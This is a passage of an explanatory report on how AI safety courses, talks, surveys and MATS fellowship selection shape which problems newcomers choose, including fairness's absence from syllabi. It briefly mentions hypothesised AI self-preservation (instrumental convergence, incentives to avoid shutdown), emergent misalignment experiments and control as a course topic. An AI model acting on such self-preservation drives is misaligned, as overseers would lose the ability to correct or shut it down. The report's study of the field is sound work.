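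BlueDot asks participants to rate each reading out of five. Adam Jones reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) that the core readings in the March 2024 course averaged 4.35 over 6,118 ratings. Videos did a little better than texts. An article on the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability shared the lowest average, 3.7. BlueDot removed the Nvidia article but kept interpretability in the course and called for a better introduction. It also looked for replacements for two other unpopular readings but found none that taught the same points.

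BlueDot's staff chose the topics and used participants' ratings mostly to decide how to teach them. Ratings would be a poor guide to which topics to include, because participants can't rate a session the course leaves out, and they may well score an enjoyable video on a minor topic above a difficult paper on an important one.

BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) gives several reasons for adding the session on robustness, unlearning and control. Researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning, participants had asked about them, and BlueDot considered them important for preventing both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Control had also fit awkwardly into the governance week. Scheduling was another factor. Most of BlueDot's other courses had eight sessions and this one had seven, so an extra week would make them match.

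Moving a reading to the optional list comes close to removing it. Jones found that a typical optional reading rarely attracted more than 20 participants, and concluded that BlueDot should focus mostly on the core readings. The long optional lists in BlueDot's units are therefore a poor guide to what most participants learn. Debate, which once took up 50 minutes of Ngo's core reading, is now on those lists.

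### Where fairness appears

None of the four versions has a unit on fairness, but the 2024 course mentioned discrimination. A core reading in its second unit, BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?*, lists discrimination among the harms AI already causes, along with invasions of privacy and disinformation. It then turns to bioterrorism, war and loss of control. The unit's other core readings include "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe" and "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning". Participants would have learned that biased AI is a real problem, but not how anyone works on it.

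Fairness is also missing from the list of seven omitted areas. BlueDot had no room for agent foundations but still counted it as part of alignment, which it didn't do for fairness. The closest entry is "technical moral philosophy", meaning research into what aims would be good for an AI to have. This includes projects that ask members of the public what principles a chatbot should follow, which is close to Gabriel's question about whose values to use. Ngo's course had also touched on that question. In a discussion prompt, he quoted Christiano's definition of alignment and asked what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a group of people instead of one person.

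This is a separated framing, and it is even more explicit in BlueDot's five-unit AI Alignment Fast-Track, which opens with a unit called "Losing control to AI". Yet the framing doesn't exclude everyone with other interests. One March 2024 graduate, about to start a master's in AI ethics, told BlueDot that the course had introduced lines of research she could pursue in her degree.

Boaz Barak's 2025 course at Harvard was broader. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) lists 19 questions the course might consider, including how AI will affect warfare, mass surveillance and individual freedom. It leaves the definition of alignment open by asking whether the goal is for AI to follow instructions, have good values, or something else. None of the questions is about discrimination, although a class on surveillance or on an AI's values could easily cover it.

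Applicants to Barak's course had to reproduce a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Barak wanted to limit numbers, and the task shows whether someone can do the work. Every student had therefore run an experiment on misalignment before the first lecture, so their later interest in the subject would be poor evidence of the lectures' effect.

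MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students at MIT, keeps the name of Ngo's course and much of its plan. The first four weeks deal mostly with where AI is heading and how it could go wrong. Later weeks cover control and oversight, interpretability and testing, and governance, which includes liability law and export controls. No week covers fairness, though a fairness researcher would probably find some familiar concerns in one of the threat models, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any machine seizing power.

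Ethics courses emphasize different topics. Stanford's Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change, for example, has a main unit on algorithmic decision-making and bias, and others on privacy, autonomous systems, and the power of private platforms. A student who started there would see biased decisions as a central problem and autonomous machines as one topic among several. Two students could each take a good introductory course and have almost no reading in common.

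### What can direct a learner

A course can direct people without persuading them of a definition of the field. In the opening session of the March 2024 course, before participants had discussed any of the content, facilitators asked them to imagine that the course had been a "wild success" and to write down how their lives were different. In the next session, participants pretended to be the only outsiders who knew that a secretive company would release a human-level AI within 24 hours, and had to decide what to do. After that exercise, it would be natural to think of the field as a race to prevent a disaster, even if the readings presented it differently.

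The final project gives learners something to show an employer, so its topic could affect what they do next. Ngo asked for at least ten hours' work over four weeks. Participants could choose projects such as training a neural network, looking for cases where a language model could do what its user intended but didn't, working through exercises for agent foundations, or examining a belief that affected whether they should do alignment research. BlueDot's 2023 projects leaned towards career planning, but in 2024 it moved them towards research, reasoning that people learn research by doing it.

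But most participants never submitted a project. In March 2024, 74% attended the last learning session and 36% submitted a project, up from 44% and 17% the year before. These are good figures for a free online course, but they mean the project could have steered only about a third of participants. Those who submitted one were presumably also the keenest, and so the most likely to have entered the field anyway. BlueDot now runs projects as a separate programme that people apply for after the course.

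The last week of Ngo's course had 30 minutes of reading on careers. The last unit of the current course takes nearly three hours with its exercises, and participants finish it by writing a one-page plan. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, one core reading in the part called "Choose your focus" covers the skills technical safety teams need. The optional readings include research agendas from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Newcomers who are unsure what to work on will therefore see what employers and funders want just as they are choosing.

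MAIA ends with a similar session and expects participants to be able to judge afterwards which problems are "tractable, neglected, or high-impact". Effective altruists have long used these criteria to compare causes. Judging problems by neglectedness counts against any that many people already work on, even though the criteria sound neutral. This is roughly why Hendrycks left present harms out of his textbook. A student who applied the criteria carefully could drop a project on biased lending even if nobody had told them that bias isn't part of alignment.

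The guides and courses also recommend one another. 80,000 Hours sends readers to courses, and BlueDot's 2024 unit on careers and MAIA's closing session both list the 80,000 Hours career review as further reading. Someone who used all three would find it hard to say which had influenced them.

Personal contacts may influence what newcomers work on more than any reading does. BlueDot advertises for course specialists who will find gaps in the field, recruit and train people to fill them, and place those people in roles, partly by introducing them to employers. Jones, who wrote the retrospective, has since gone to work on safety at Anthropic. Guest speakers brought some of the same contacts into Barak's course. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) lists seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI, where Barak works part-time. Three were from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind,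 and three from organisations that test AI systems or study how to control them. Barak worries about his conflict of interest, and says that he knows OpenAI's research best and finds it easier to get speakers from there, whereas a lecturer who worked part-time for a civil rights group would no doubt have different contacts.

About 1% of respondents to BlueDot's March 2024 survey complained of too much focus on careers, and one found the last sessions "out of touch and out of character" after such an educational start. BlueDot replied that learning about careers is education too, and that its course page makes the purpose clear.

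Comparing two rounds of BlueDot's course would be a rough test of whether a course's content affects which projects participants choose. The March 2024 round had no session on robustness and unlearning, and the June round did. Jobs and funding can't have changed much in three months, so if sessions steer people, more of the June participants should have chosen projects on those topics. The comparison wouldn't be clean, because June participants could also look at finished projects from March and kept the same discussion group throughout. But it would come closer to isolating the effect of a syllabus than asking graduates whether they liked the course.

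### Is a narrow syllabus a good idea?

The best argument for narrowing a course is that participants have little time. Some said in the survey the reading took longer than BlueDot had estimated, and one put the total at more than five hours a week. Adding a topic means cutting something else. Barak kept his course broad and calls it a "tasting menu", but he worries that it can't go deep into anything and that students may learn less without enough practical work.

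On this view, it was reasonable to cut agent foundations. Most beginners could not apply difficult mathematics after a single week, but a week on testing can prepare them to run a small test. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, theory that needs decades will also come too late to help. Anyone interested can still find the subject, since BlueDot's list of omissions points to further resources.

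However, BlueDot itself isn't sure that future systems will resemble today's. If they don't, a generation of researchers who trained only on language models will have learned some of the wrong things. Cutting topics from a course also does the most damage to the smallest research areas. Interpretability could lose its unit and still attract people through podcasts, papers and fellowships, but an area with a few dozen researchers might depend on two or three newcomers a year.

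BlueDot's way of deciding what to teach is also somewhat circular. It asks experts what the field needs, trains people to meet those needs and helps place them in jobs, and some of those people will become the experts it asks next. An approach with few jobs gets no unit, so it attracts few newcomers and later looks as if nobody wanted it. Fields need some way to abandon ideas that aren't working, but this process can't distinguish a bad idea from one that is merely hard to teach in a week.

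Another complaint is that courses on aligning AI with people contain very little about people. Ngo's course has only one core reading that is mainly about how hard it is to work out what humans value, and it takes ten minutes. Psychologists and political scientists were studying what people value, and how groups settle disagreements about it, long before anyone trained neural networks. BlueDot could answer that its technical course is for technical people and that it has other courses for everyone else.

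It could say the same about fairness, which has its own university courses and a much larger literature. That is a decent reason not to give fairness a week, but a weaker one for omitting it from the list of what the course doesn't cover, because newcomers need to know a subject has been left out before they can look for it elsewhere. In 2024 BlueDot put that list in the last learning unit, next to the project ideas, and if attendance was like March's, about a quarter of participants weren't there to discuss it. Moving the list to the first unit and adding a paragraph on fairness would take perhaps five minutes of the course.

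## What exposure to the arguments does to beliefs

The definition of alignment in a course or book can influence people only if they accept it, or at least the worry behind it. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people how dangerous they think AI is before and after they encounter an argument, or by comparing people who know the argument with people who don't. None of the studies below measured whether anyone had adopted a merged or a separated framing. The closest they come is measuring how much people worry about extinction and whether that worry displaces concern about bias and other present harms.

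### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. One objection was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

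Attendees took the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming nobody did much to impede the companies building it. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both times.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest possible increase because these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

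| Prior knowledge of the subject | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole group. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to show that the talk put experts off. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the larger shift among newcomers wasn't just due to their having more room to move up.

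Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which could explain part of this pattern. People strongly affected by the talk might look back and decide that they had known very little, while people it barely affected might feel that they had heard the arguments before.

The study also had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have changed their answers because they had an hour to think. Others may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the talk's effect. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, had an interest in finding that the talk worked, though he and Kestin point out several of these weaknesses.

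The audience had chosen to come, and most were already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The audience is therefore a poor sample of the public, but a better stand-in for people who sign up for a course on AI safety, who also choose to hear the argument. The talk probably did persuade some newcomers, but everyone answered the second survey right after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

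### Five months after a conversation

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had lastingly affected their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work.

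These are high figures for a single conversation, but Gates didn't ask the researchers which way their beliefs had changed. One who came away surer that the danger was exaggerated could truthfully have said yes. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since their interviewer was the one asking. Still, the answers weren't purely random, because people who had said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

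The link between belief and action was weaker. None of the people who did something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on it, they tended to want to know which projects were close to their existing skills and interests. Gates concluded that people who already have a research programme need specific problems related to their work more than general philosophical ideas. If that is right, an introduction could convince a computer-vision researcher that AI is dangerous without changing what they work on, because it never mentioned a project they could do.

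### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked whether experts who know more about AI safety are also more concerned. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. They rated their familiarity with several ideas. One was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to do things like stay in operation.

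Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.) But experts often don't know specialised terms from outside their own area. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning textbooks.

The experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the subject. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

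Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. If so, an introduction that taught them the main ideas would make many of them more concerned. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, while people who find the worry silly will probably stop reading soon.

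Field's sample includes people who fit the second reading. About 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through an AI safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work. They also strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, scoring 1.6 out of 5 for agreement, compared with 3.3 for academics. Even a group this small could produce much of a weak correlation.

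Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. About half of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence". Some of them must therefore have accepted roughly the same idea without knowing the term. Familiarity with the vocabulary may reflect how much contact someone has had with the safety community more than whether they have thought about the problem.

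Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two readings. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. The passages were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction.

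Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that a few pages are enough to change an expert's mind. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage if random assignment split them evenly, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for under five minutes is also very different from discussing the subject every week for two months.

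Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. This fits Gates's finding, cited by Field, that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by and for people in their field to more philosophical writing. This preference may help explain why Bostrom's book and a paper by a working engineer can have very different effects on the same reader, even if both define the problem the same way.

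The other two studies don't settle which reading is right. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports a weak link in the same direction as Field's, with researchers who had already heard of AI safety somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. At Harvard, people who knew a lot about the subject began with about the same estimates as people who knew little. But they had all chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the sample presumably missed people who knew little and weren't worried.

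### Does fear of extinction displace other worries?

An introduction with a separated framing might also make people care less about bias and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by far the largest experiment on the subject, with 10,800 people. They ran it three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

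Participants saw five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have.

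The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
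| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If stories about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). In June, the same measure rose by 0.11 points. The P value for the June result implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, at least among Americans. The February result suggests that reading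 about extinction may even make people slightly more worried about immediate harms, perhaps because it makes AI in general seem more powerful.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias. But a participant could rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, while a doctoral student with one thesis to write may have to drop one problem to work on the other, however serious both seem. Some introductions also describe present harms as outside the field or already well handled, which the headlines did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

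Present harms may also be a better way to get people interested in the first place. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue from the results that public concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they are studying their own line of work. If they are right, Christian had good reason to open his book with biased software.

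### What AI researchers say worries them most

By the summer of 2024, AI researchers had been hearing public warnings of extinction for well over a year. That June and July, a team from University College London (UCL) surveyed them for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

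People answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of them. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this finding as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

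The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. A separate category, alignment and control, made up 4.0%, and many safety researchers would count it as the same worry. Since one answer could fall into up to three categories, the two together cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. Bias made up 4.5%, and the difficulty of seeing inside AI models 3.8%. The three problems that introductions either merge or separate therefore got small and roughly similar shares. Most researchers were more worried about something else, often how people would use the technology.

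Other ways of asking give very different results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Katja Grace and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is compatible with the UCL result, since someone can believe there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as their main worry because they see it every day.

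Giving people a list also changes their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Of these experts, 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The comparison with the UCL survey is loose because a dangerous capability need not threaten extinction, but a study that reports only one of these percentages can make the same profession look alarmed or relaxed.

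The UCL survey contains some hints about where people's worries come from. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. As with Field's correlation, the belief could have led to the worry, or the worry to an interest in the subject. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men, and it seems hard to explain this difference by their choice of introductory book. More likely, many people already have some idea of which harms matter before they open such a book, and choose their reading accordingly.

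The UCL team compared people's worries with their gender, their sector and several of their opinions, but not with the problems they worked on. A researcher who worries most about disinformation may work on speeding up image recognition. In all this research, nobody checked whether the people whose worries changed went on to choose a different problem.

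## What career and application data show about newcomers' choice of problems

Career records can show what people did after an introduction, which opinion surveys leave out. For example, BlueDot Impact followed up on its 2022 alignment course and found that 18 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were by early 2024.

BlueDot took the first number from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. Staff got the second by looking each person up online for signs of work motivated by AI safety and by surveying alumni in January 2024. They were judging their own course and had to decide what counted as AI safety work. BlueDot also didn't reliably track attendance in 2022 or know who did the readings, so it is unclear how many of the 342 took much of the course, and some of the 123 may have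 attended little or nothing.

### How many entrants the course can claim

Some of the 105 people who entered the field would have done so without the course. The table shows how many could be credited to the course if that share was a quarter, half or three quarters. BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 a student, and the last column assumes that it spent this on all 342 students.

| Would have entered anyway | Entered because of the course | Share of the 342 | Cost per extra entrant |
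|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 79 | 23% | £1,900 |
| Half | 53 | 15% | £2,900 |
| Three quarters | 26 | 8% | £5,700 |
| 81% (BlueDot's own estimate) | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

BlueDot's estimate of 20 is lower than any of the three scenarios because it leaves out the 85 entrants who already wanted to work in the field. The estimate is probably too low, since many people plan a career change and never make it. If 25 of the 85 would have given up without the course, the total rises to 45. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI safety a much more visible career, which might have brought in some of the 20 even without the course.

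80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses a more conservative assumption. It says that BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles, and that even a 10% effect on those people's chances of joining the field would amount to nearly 100 careers. For the 2022 course, the same 10% would amount to about ten careers. 80,000 Hours offers the figure as an illustration, not an estimate.

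BlueDot could narrow the range by looking up the applicants it turned down. It received 450 applications and accepted 342, so about 108 people got no offer. Suppose a fifth of those 108 were working on AI safety by 2024. If the same share of accepted applicants would have done so without the course, that would be 68 people, leaving 55 of the 123 attributable to the course. Even 55 would probably be too high, because the accepted applicants were presumably stronger to begin with. It would be fairer to compare only people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out.

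These calculations measure only recruitment, because BlueDot counted all AI safety work as a single category. If the course had moved all 85 people with existing plans from interpretability to governance, every number in the table would be the same.

### Who decides what MATS fellows work on

Data from the MATS fellowship bear more directly on steering because they include fellows' research topics. In summer 2023, 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors. About a third of their final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, there were 63 fellows, and 44% of the research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control.

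The summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability, while the 44% covers all kinds of interpretability, so comparing them slightly exaggerates the change. Mechanistic interpretability's share of fellows' talks still nearly doubled in six months, from about a fifth to 37%.

A change in what newcomers read is unlikely to explain this. Every version of BlueDot's alignment course from 2022 to 2024 had a single unit on interpretability, and winter applicants had probably seen much the same material as summer applicants. The mentors had changed much more. Sixteen of the 23 winter mentors were new, and Neel Nanda, a returning mentor who specialises in mechanistic interpretability, took ten fellows.

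MATS chose its mentors first, then let them pick fellows to suit their projects. With about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it worried that backing too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally steer the whole field. It decided that the winter programme had too much mechanistic interpretability, and planned to reduce interpretability of all kinds to 35% of research in summer 2024 and increase oversight and control to 27%.

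Interpretability was still the most popular area among the 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors who had applied for the next two programmes. MATS could plan to cut interpretability anyway because it allocated the places. It had less success expanding areas where mentors were scarce. For summer 2023, it approached seven people about mentoring research on governance and strategy, and only one was interested.

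In summer 2023, MATS offered all its fellows Alignment 201, a more advanced AI Safety Fundamentals course. About a quarter of fellows attended none of the discussions and only 15% attended all four, partly because some mentors told their fellows to treat the course as a low priority. About a quarter of fellows had complete control over the direction of their research, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between.

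This is fairly good evidence that mentor places decide which projects get done, but it doesn't rule out an influence from introductions. Applicants and mentors both liked interpretability best, so it's hard to tell who was following whom. Mentors were also newcomers once, and two of that winter's MATS mentors, Alex Turner and Stephen Casper, credit *Superintelligence* with influencing their move into AI safety. A book that influences a future mentor could affect the mix of projects ten years later, even among fellows who have never read it.

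The data also can't show whether anyone chose AI safety over fairness research. MATS selected mentors by how likely they were to reduce catastrophic risk. A student who read Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and went to work on biased lending would probably never have applied, so the data would not show even a large effect of introductions steering newcomers toward fairness work.

### The summer 2026 applicants

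By 2026 the programme had doubled in size. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes it as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. An unsigned set of analyses, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), gives much more detail about who applied. It draws on individual application records, so it appears to come from inside MATS. Its text doesn't always match its tables. For example, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The figures below come from the tables.

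According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, at least one mentor listed 189 of them as acceptable, and 126 received offers. Applications had risen nearly fivefold from 461 in summer 2023. Transformer reported a twentyfold rise, though it may have counted differently.

Most applicants hadn't committed to one kind of work. They could choose among five tracks, including empirical research, theory and policy, and selected 1.6 on average. Empirical research was by far the most popular, with 1,683 applicants.

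*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* breaks part of the programme down by research area. A "stream" is one mentor, or a small group of mentors who choose fellows together. The last column is the number of people on mentors' lists divided by the number of streams.

| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | On a mentor's list | Listed per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 5.1 |
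| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 4.5 |

Interpretability streams drew over 50% more applicants on average than control streams, but streams in all three areas listed about five people each. Interpretability had 31% of the applicants in the table, 25% of the streams and 26% of the people listed. If applicants' interests had determined the mix, its share of the people listed should have been closer to 31%. The evidence from control and oversight is less clear. That area had 32% of the applicants, 41% of the streams and 37% of the people listed, which is about halfway between its shares of applicants and streams.

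The table leaves out Nanda, who ran a separate selection process, so it understates both the interest in interpretability and the number of places for it. It also counts many people more than once. The applicant counts for the three areas add up to 1,930, but at most 1,059 people reached the stage of applying to streams, so on average each applied in nearly two areas. If an introduction had persuaded someone that only one of these problems mattered, that person would presumably have applied in only one area.

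Skills and the availability of places affected which streams people could join. Interpretability mentors strongly favoured applicants who were good at mathematics, while control mentors gave more weight to software engineering. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted offers, and 90 of them joined a stream they had listed as a preference. Of those 90, 40 joined their first choice and 24 joined their fourth choice or lower. Those 24 didn't necessarily change direction, because a fourth choice could be on the same problem as the first.

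Fellows have some say in their projects after they arrive. Anthropic's mentors, for instance, pitch projects to their fellows, who can also pitch their own ideas before MATS matches people by preference. But the range of subjects depends on MATS, which added a biosecurity track in its autumn 2026 programme.

The job market then favours people who work on problems that already have a team. For a 2026 report on talent needs, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. Most technical teams wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. The safest choice for a newcomer is therefore a project with a well-known mentor on a problem that already has funding.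 Competition strengthens the incentive to choose such a project. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026.

Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect that within two years AI will do more of the routine experiments and people who can invent new research agendas will be more valuable. Inventing an agenda requires deciding what the problem is, so a definition learned from an introduction might then matter more than it does now.

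### Ranking the risks in the expected order

MATS also asked its 2026 applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another of the unsigned analyses, divides applicants into fifths by this score. In the top fifth, 15.1% got onto at least one mentor's list, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth.

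The MATS website confirms the size of the programme, but MATS does not appear to have published this result itself. The analysis also omits the reference order, so readers cannot tell where bias appeared in it, or whether it appeared at all.

If the figures are right, they show how selection can look like persuasion. Applicants scored about 69 on average. Those on mentors' lists averaged about 77, assuming that the people listed from each fifth were typical of it. A survey of the new fellows would therefore show them closer to the reference order than applicants as a whole, although nobody had changed their mind. If the fellows had all taken the same introductory course, someone reading the survey could easily credit the course with the difference.

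The table in the unsigned analysis suggests that about half of the fourfold gap arose late in the process, when mentors were making the decisions. Of the best-matched fifth, 30.7% reached a mentor's work test or interview, compared with 15.8% of the worst-matched. Among those who got that far, about 49% of the first group and 24% of the second made a mentor's list. The best-matched candidates were therefore about twice as likely to pass each step. This conflicts with the analysis's claim that most of the gap arose in earlier screening, before mentors compared candidates.

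Mentors may have rejected people for their opinions, or applicants who knew the field well may have both ranked the risks in the usual order and written better research proposals. The analysis doesn't compare applicants with equal skills, so it can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the programme is selecting people who already differ.

Introductions could still have contributed earlier, by teaching some applicants the usual order. The best evidence on this would be a record of which courses each applicant had taken. MATS asked applicants about this, but a fault in the application form swapped the questions about courses with those about research programmes, which made many of the answers unreliable. So the analysis could use only how many kinds of experience applicants ticked, such as courses, research programmes and jobs. That number predicted who made a mentor's list barely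 better than chance.

### What people in the field credit

Another way to look for steering is to ask people what influenced them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, has done this twice. For its 2020 survey, it chose respondents it expected to have a large positive impact and asked them to brainstorm everything since their teens that had increased that impact, then pick four things. They gave 867 answers. In about 62% of these, respondents didn't name any particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group, and some credited things like a supportive family.

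Respondents also rated 34 organisations, works and discussion groups chosen by Open Philanthropy. None received more than a tenth of the total credit. The rankings depended partly on how Open Philanthropy weighted each person's answers. OpenAI did much better when the people Open Philanthropy thought most promising got more weight, because many of them worked at OpenAI and rated their employer highly. Respondents knew that a major funder could see their names, which may have led them to rate the projects it supported more highly.

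*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that, of the 329 people in the 2023 survey, 25% named a university group among their four main influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Yudkowsky was the most frequently named author, at 11%, and 4% named Bostrom. Neither Christian nor Russell appears in the published list, which goes down to influences with five mentions.

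Only five people, or 2%, named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, even though there are 123 BlueDot alumni in the field. This may be partly because the survey covered work on all global catastrophes, not just AI, and because a course can help someone without being among the four biggest influences on their career. Some people may also have credited a university group for a course it taught. For example, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalls joining the AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends, so he could reasonably have named the syllabus, the group or the friends.

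Neither survey asked which problem people would otherwise have worked on. The 2020 survey did ask whether some other event would have had a similar effect on a person's impact in general. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentioned a separate survey of 70 people that asked roughly "what converted you", which is also a question about recruitment.

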